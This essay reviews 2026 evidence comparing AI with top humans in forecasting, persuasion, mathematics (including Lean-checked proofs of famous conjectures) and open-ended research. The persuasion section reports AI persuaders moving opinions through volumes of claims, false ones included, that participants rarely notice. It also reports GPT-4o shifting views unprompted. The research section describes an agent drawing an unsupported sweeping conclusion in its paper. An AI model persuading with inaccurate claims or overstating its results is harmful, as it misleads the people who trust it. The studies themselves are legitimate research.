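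The difference in cost is easier to believe. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two are equally accurate, AI is already the better choice for many purposes.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether something will happen in the next few months. But people making decisions often want to know what will happen if they choose one option instead of another. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts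 at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They are working on a new test.

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not reveal a cause. Suppose an election has no effect on the economy, and there is a 50% chance of a recession before the vote. In a recession, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the economy is still bad a year later 70% of the time. Without a recession, the two figures are 40% and 20%. The chance of a bad economy next year is then 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. A voter could easily conclude that the opposition harms the economy, when the gap exists only because a recession makes both an opposition win and a bad economy the next year more likely.

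A forecaster can reduce this problem by asking the question separately for each situation, here with and without a recession. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a team of people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them at a modest cost. At least one company already does something similar. No study has shown how well the method works, and it still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

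Causal forecasts are hard to check in the real world because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ, which gives them a correct answer to compare forecasts with. It is not yet known whether a system that makes good causal forecasts in a game with fixed rules would also make them in politics or economics.

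Researchers also have to wait for the answers to questions about the distant future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly short-term ones. The question about Mars, for example, may not count towards anyone's score until 2030. A forecaster at the startup Mantic thinks humans are still better at forecasting years ahead, but he agrees that competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Researchers might avoid the wait by building a model with no knowledge of recent events and asking it about years that have already passed, but they would have to make sure that nothing in its training gave away what happened.

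Evidence about forecasting accuracy comes slowly, even for humans. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. If AI systems entered a similar tournament today, the first comparable results would arrive in about 2029.

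## Controlled experiments on persuasion

A persuasion experiment gives a result within minutes, while a forecast may take months to check. Researchers ask people for an opinion, have them talk to a human or an AI system, and then ask again. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, a clear difference in how much opinions change is good evidence that one kind of persuader is more effective.

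The older experiments did not clearly favor humans or AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations on average. But individual results varied a lot. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the models tested were as old as GPT-3.

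### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence about expert persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

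In the first three experiments, participants recruited online rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. Software then randomly assigned each of them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat with an AI system about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations were in text and typically lasted 14 minutes, with six turns. Afterwards the participants rated their agreement again.

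A persuader's effect is how much further agreement moved than in the control group, after adjusting for things like the initial rating. An effect of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

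The human experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. The debaters had competed at world championship level. Before the first experiment, each also got used to the chat software in about five practice conversations, which took an hour and a half in total, but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
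|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship debaters, with practice | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Also practised against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

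AI moved people by about 14 points relative to the control chat, so the elite debaters achieved roughly two-thirds of its effect.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against AI, review their past results and see what AI would have written at important moments. It is hard to say how much this helped. AI's lead hardly changes in the table, but the paper also gives an estimate that compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, and there the lead before coaching is 6.0. By that measure, coaching may have closed about a third of the gap.

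Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates for 275 individual persuaders (the 43 coached debaters appear twice), and none was above AI. This is weaker evidence about the very best persuaders than it sounds. Before coaching, each debater had only about 18 conversations, which is too few to measure one person well. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much persuaders differ, which gave a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If that is right, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above average to match AI. But the model assumes a normal distribution, and a sample of 56 debaters provides little information about the most persuasive person among millions.

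### What happened at human speed

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. So in the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably keep to the requested length, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment and the goal was 51, they would ask it for 42 words from then on. By the end, the restricted messages averaged 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

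The restriction reduced AI's effect by 4.2 points. The coached debaters were 4.1 points behind unrestricted AI, so they were about as persuasive as the restricted AI.

This suggests that AI's lead came from writing more text, faster. Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text mattered because it contained more factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

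The participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, their ratings for its arguments and for how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, while those for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

The evidence for the restriction's effect is stronger than the evidence about claims, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. The restriction changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered more. The restricted AI also still had instructions to persuade with information, which may be a poor strategy for 50-word messages. With a better strategy, it might have beaten the debaters even at their own speed.

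The humans, however, didn't seem to have a better strategy. For 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with questions about physics, logic and probability. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an AI adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. In another of the paper's experiments, participants followed AI advisers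 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the humans were ordinary participants, so we can't infer much from this about the best human persuaders.

### Is a faster writer a better persuader?

There is a good case for saying yes. Someone who hires a persuader wants people to change their minds, and AI was better at that than every group of humans in the study. Speed is part of ability in many other tasks too. When Leela beats a grandmaster at blitz chess, the win counts even though Leela calculates faster. The text also had to be relevant. The AI systems had to respond to each person's objections with dozens of suitable claims, almost instantly, and no human in the experiments could do that.

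There is also a good case for saying no. At equal length and speed, the coached debaters were just as persuasive, so there is no sign that AI had better arguments or a deeper understanding of people. Some of AI's lead may come from the rules of the experiment, which kept the humans from pasting text or starting to type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words within seconds, and a team of debaters could divide the research and the writing. Nobody has tested whether either would catch up with AI.

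*This House Debates AI* (2026) gives some support to this second answer. In the study, a language model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, and independent raters judged the anonymised debates. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness and evidence.

The source of AI's lead suggests how much the lead could grow. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, 74 claims would add another 2.6 points. But in a 14-minute conversation that would mean a claim every 11 seconds, which few people could take in. AI has probably gained most of what it can from making more claims, so to pull much further ahead it would need better arguments, or a better choice of arguments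 for each person.

### Donations

People's stated opinions are easier to change than their behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI system about something else.

The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, so they knew the cause better than almost any other fundraisers would. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was more than three times as large, though that ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

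The researchers didn't repeat the speed restriction here, so it isn't clear whether volume also explains this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations full of information were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave Claude a narrower instruction, to explain what a donation would achieve.

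The donation experiment also involved only a £1 bonus and a cause that most people approve of. Giving away part of that bonus is too small a sacrifice to test some researchers' prediction that AI won't be better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their agreement, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not statistically different from zero. AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

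Some of AI's lead lasted beyond the conversation, but most of it disappeared. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

Much of the fading probably happens in the first month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Both studies measured how much of the effect remained after one experiment. People who talk to the same AI system every day might be affected much more, or might learn to ignore it.

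### Outside the experiment

The participants had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure and doesn't ask whether people accept AI outreach as legitimate. A voter can delete a long campaign message without reading it. Such avoidance affects how much influence AI will have, but it undermines the comparison with humans only if people would avoid AI more than they would avoid a canvasser.

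The persuaders were also strangers, so they lacked the trust that a doctor or an old friend starts with. AI's lead may not hold against people who have that trust. The study also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

The biggest gap in the evidence is speech. People talk several times faster than the debaters wrote, and an AI system can't speak 294 words in a second. If AI leads in text because of volume, a spoken conversation should remove much of that lead. At the rates in the experiment, six messages contain about 1,760 words from AI and 320 from a debater. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations with GPT-4o, where transcripts averaged about 1,350 words in ten minutes for both speakers combined.

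Spoken AI can change opinions. Frantzi and colleagues had 616 people either talk about feminism with GPT-4o or, in a control group, record their own views. When the model took the position that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved about 1 point on an 11-point scale. When it took the opposite position, they moved 0.4 points the other way, though nobody had told it to persuade. But the study had no human persuaders. *The Sound of Persuasion*, in which 4,300 people talked with AI on the phone, also had none, because it was designed to compare male and female voices. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* did compare AI and human voices, but participants only listened to recordings or read transcripts and said whether they would comply.

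The best comparison of live speech favours humans, but it is old. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to collect late payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI for the first five days and others to humans throughout. By the fifth day, AI had collected less than humans, and the gap was 12% of the amount overdue. Humans then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8% by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. Borrowers were less likely to promise AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promises they made to it.

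The lender's system made its biggest improvement in late 2021, before today's language models, so the result is a poor guide to how well a current model would do. Borrowers' reluctance to keep promises may be harder to fix, because better arguments won't necessarily help if borrowers feel no obligation to a machine. Choi and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did, but the AI's success rate fell by 80% when it began calls by saying that it was AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

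No experiment seems to have compared AI with face-to-face persuasion by randomly assigning people to either an AI system or a skilled canvasser at their door. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call in-person deep canvassing, a long conversation on the doorstep, the gold standard for lasting attitude change on divisive topics.

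## Unsolved problems in mathematics

When an AI system solves a problem that no human has solved, it can't have copied the answer, and it has done something that the best mathematicians tried and failed to do. But these results don't come from controlled experiments, so we often don't know how many other problems the system failed to solve, or how much of the work the mathematicians using it did themselves.

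### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has nearly 2n. Carefully scaled grids have somewhat more, but Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

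On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The disproof means that, for some fixed ε, arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed n^(1+ε). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists it among the problems that AI solved autonomously, and reports that Noga Alon of Princeton called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

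On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to move points, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial rule, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), reverses this one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches area or volume near each point, and in this example it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial rule whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial rule.

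Fable's counterexample, which applies in higher dimensions, fits in a tweet. To verify it, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and check that the rule sends two different points to the same place. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have done so. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, and Alpöge said that Fable worked on it during the World Cup final. There is no sign that anyone supplied Fable with the answer.

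### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the institute chose in 2000. The institute has so far recognised a solution to only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

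In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. The effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to Guardian figures repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. It also reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed the same route as he and Alpöge. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing.

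The dispute affects what we can conclude about AI from the result. Even if OpenAI knew only that its rivals were close, it had learned that the problem was probably solvable with existing methods. That gave it part of the advantage that contestants have over researchers. If OpenAI also knew its rivals' approach, its system did less of the difficult work. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were using AI too, so their approach wasn't a purely human contribution.

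By late November OpenAI's proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they hadn't finished checking it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described their proof as readable but incomplete, according to Torres's (2026) summary of the main documents and reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

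### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, while Quanta Magazine, which Torres cites, counts 377. The counts may differ because several manuscripts can concern the same problem. According to Quanta, most of the results came from a single prompt. If so, people guided the model very little after it started.

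In mid-November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on computer-checked proofs, noted that many of OpenAI's formal proofs had not yet gone through the standard tests. We should therefore treat the release as a mixture of proved theorems and unconfirmed claims.

The release was also less relevant to some fields than its size suggests. In *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, Peyré (2026) found only one result connected to his own research in applied mathematics.

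### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their distribution to the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

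The zeros determine how far the primes can stray from a smooth estimate of their number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate of how many primes there are up to x is wrong by less than

√x × ln(x) / 8π

For x = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the number of primes up to a million as 78,498 and the estimate as about 78,627, so the actual error is 129. Computers could already check individual cases like this one, but a proof establishes the limit for every x.

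On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, but no conventional paper. The next day the organisations behind the code's programming language and its main mathematical library certified the proof of the original hypothesis as correct.

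thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's note. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero at many points with high multiplicity, meaning that its derivatives are zero there as well. This is difficult to imitate with whole numbers, because there is no obvious way to differentiate them.

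Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge found this astonishing. He writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

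The timeline in his note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. No one seems to have published how much computing it took.

By this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, while Claude found much of the proof. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge is an unusually good mathematician. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton and won a prize for the top young mathematics researcher in the United States. We don't know whether a less able mathematician could have got the same proof from Claude.

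Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public the day before he published. Anyone can check the proof by running the code, so this is no reason to doubt it. But running the code can't confirm his account of who contributed what.

### What a proof in Lean guarantees

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematical arguments in enough detail for a computer to check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows logically from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that this is very different from asking one AI model to mark another's work, because the kernel follows fixed rules. NVIDIA's AI graders gave too much credit to flawed olympiad proofs, whereas the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

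But the kernel only checks that the code proves the theorem as somebody stated it in Lean. If that statement differs from the original problem, the proof can be correct without solving it.

For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version would be that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If somebody leaves out "larger than n", 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement for every n. Lean would accept that proof, but the conjecture would still be open. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that this kind of mistake causes no visible failure, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original.

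Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres matches them with the checks on the Riemann proof:

1. **Does the formal statement match the original problem?** Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described it more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient version.
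2. **Does the code compile?** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Dozens of other people also compiled the code without finding an error.
3. **Does it prove the theorem as stated?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the same as the one in Mathlib. Sutherland also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.
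4. **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

The proof could be wrong only if all these programs missed the same error or experts misread Mathlib's statement. Both seem very unlikely. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was right at 98 or 99% before the Lean community announced its result.

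The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to assess because OpenAI provided both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in a paper that Torres summarises that the two don't correspond. If the Lean proof passes all four tests, the theorem is true even if the written proof contains a mistake. But the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof works, and that is the version mathematicians would read to learn why the theorem is true.

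The Clay Institute hasn't yet recognised the Riemann proof. Its rules require that a proof be published, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said these rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet.

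This may change fairly quickly. Datta reports that one team shortened the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 and confirmed that it was correct, so most of the original lines were probably unnecessary.

### A mathematician without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and his approach was completely different. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, called the draft credible and without major gaps. But about eight hours later Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo said the draft wasn't fit for submission.

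If Masullo can repair the draft, one of the best humans was about to solve the problem without AI. AI's lead would then be mainly in speed, since Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on the problem and Masullo spent 12 years. Alpöge had dreamed of solving it since at least 2014, though, so six weeks understates his preparation. If the draft is beyond repair, there is still no human proof, and nobody can say how long one would have taken.

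### The failed attempts

Companies can keep quiet about failures on unsolved problems, as they can about bad results in unofficial contest runs. If a company tries a thousand problems and solves ten, readers may see only the ten successes.

Claude's earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much work can precede one announcement. In August Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result about what share of the zeros have a real part of 1/2. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of Claude vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the result, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean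 proof. Anthropic reported the failure alongside a success, and if Claude had found nothing, we might never have heard of the attempt.

Fixing the list of problems in advance gives a better measure of the success rate. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set does this with 68 unsolved problems, and AI solved 2 of them, or about 3%, within the allotted budget. The 95% interval is 0.4% to 10% if we treat the list as a random sample of similar problems.

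We can learn little from the October release without knowing how many problems OpenAI's model tried. If it also solved 3% of them, it would have needed to try almost 13,000 to get 377 results. If it solved half, it would have needed about 750. The headline would have been the same in either case, although the second model would be far more capable.

But a 3% success rate doesn't show that AI is worse than the best mathematicians. Mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 problems when Epoch chose them. If a top mathematician had the same budget for each problem, the expected number of solutions might well be less than two. We would need to run that comparison to know.

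Mathematicians don't publish most of their failures either. Most attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years left no published result. Unpublished failures are therefore a good reason to doubt claims about how reliably AI solves problems, but not its ability to solve some problems that the best humans couldn't.

It is also hard to argue that the companies just picked problems that happened to be easy for AI. thezvi points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very powerful AI. The objection is stronger for the October results, because few people had heard of most of those problems before OpenAI announced the answers.

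### Will AI surpass mathematicians?

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal that week, expects AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He thinks people will come up with new theories and frameworks, AI will work out some of the technical details, and mathematicians will keep redefining what counts as a technical detail.

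Deng is probably right that mathematicians stopped thinking of long calculations as research once machines could do them. But if mathematicians can always reclassify whatever AI learns to do as something other than research, his prediction is nearly impossible to disprove. A more useful prediction would name in advance some work that AI won't be able to do.

Several mathematicians have named theory-building, or inventing definitions and frameworks that others then use, as something AI might not be able to do. Tsimerman is sceptical because people earlier said that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would solve contest problems but never do research.

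Experts have underestimated AI in other cases too. In October, 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and guessed "maybe 2050". In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet at even odds that nobody would prove it by the end of 2026, and he lost. These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but they aren't evidence that it can build theories.

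Peyré defended the value of human work two days after the Riemann announcement, so his view of AI was up to date. He accepts that AI can find proofs he would have missed, but thinks it is still weak at asking good questions and at noticing that two distant problems may share an idea. In his work on how cells develop, the hard part is often finding a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about the cells. He finds these questions by talking to biologists about what they measured and what they can reasonably assume, and he would find it very hard to hand this work over to AI.

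The results of 2026 mostly support Peyré's view about who chooses the questions. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, the Clay Institute had put Navier–Stokes on a list, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. But nobody seems to have seriously tested whether AI could have chosen good problems itself. A company that wants publicity has good reason to pick a well-known problem, even if its model could suggest more interesting ones.

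The Riemann proof is less favourable to Deng's view about theories. Alpöge supplied the general approach, but choosing a chain of √X lifts is more than a technical detail, and he describes it as one of many such ideas. Deng could reply that Claude still worked within a human plan and used human theories. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

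### Evidence that would settle it

Mathematicians may be able to partly answer whether AI can build theories by studying the Riemann proof. In March Tao said that people prize problems like this one because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If mathematicians find that Claude introduced a concept in the code, and that this concept also solves other problems, it will be much harder to argue that AI can't build theories. If they find only a huge combination of known methods, Deng's position will look stronger, although no human had managed to combine them.

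To find out how much Alpöge contributed, researchers could give one copy of the same version of Claude his starting ideas but no further help, and give another copy only the statement of the hypothesis. Neither copy could have been exposed to the finished proof. If the second copy succeeded, Claude didn't need Alpöge's skilled guidance. Researchers could repeat the test with ordinary graduate students guiding the model on other problems.

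Measuring the success rate requires more fixed lists of problems like Epoch's, with every attempt and its cost made public. Top mathematicians should attempt some of the same problems with and without AI. Currently, a mathematician who solves more problems with AI than without it may still do no better than AI working alone.

Choosing questions is the hardest ability to test, because a question's value may take decades to become clear. Researchers could start by asking AI systems and mathematicians to propose problems in the same field, then asking other experts which problems they would most like to work on, without telling them who proposed each one. A stronger test would be to count, some years later, how many useful theorems had come from each side's questions and definitions. If AI's questions did as well as those of the best mathematicians, the main remaining argument for human superiority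 in mathematics would no longer hold.

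## Long and loosely defined work

A researcher or an architect gets a vague request and works on it for days or weeks, and then other people judge the result. Like most professional work, this has no opponent, answer key or program that can check a proof. The evidence that AI has passed the best humans is much weaker here than in contests or mathematics. In several of the main studies, leading models fell short even of ordinary professionals.

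### Six days to write a research paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software and work through many steps on their own. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that others had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it has seen before.

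Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs, more money for processors, and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

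But the agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. They began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the results were weak and moved on to something less interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. The paper's reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

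Each agent could also ask another AI system to review its drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model failed in much the same way, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The first harness is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the failure.

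The study is small, with two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they point out. However, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed experiments, so a blind reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

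A bigger limitation is that no human attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on theirs. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that a top researcher would have done better in the same time.

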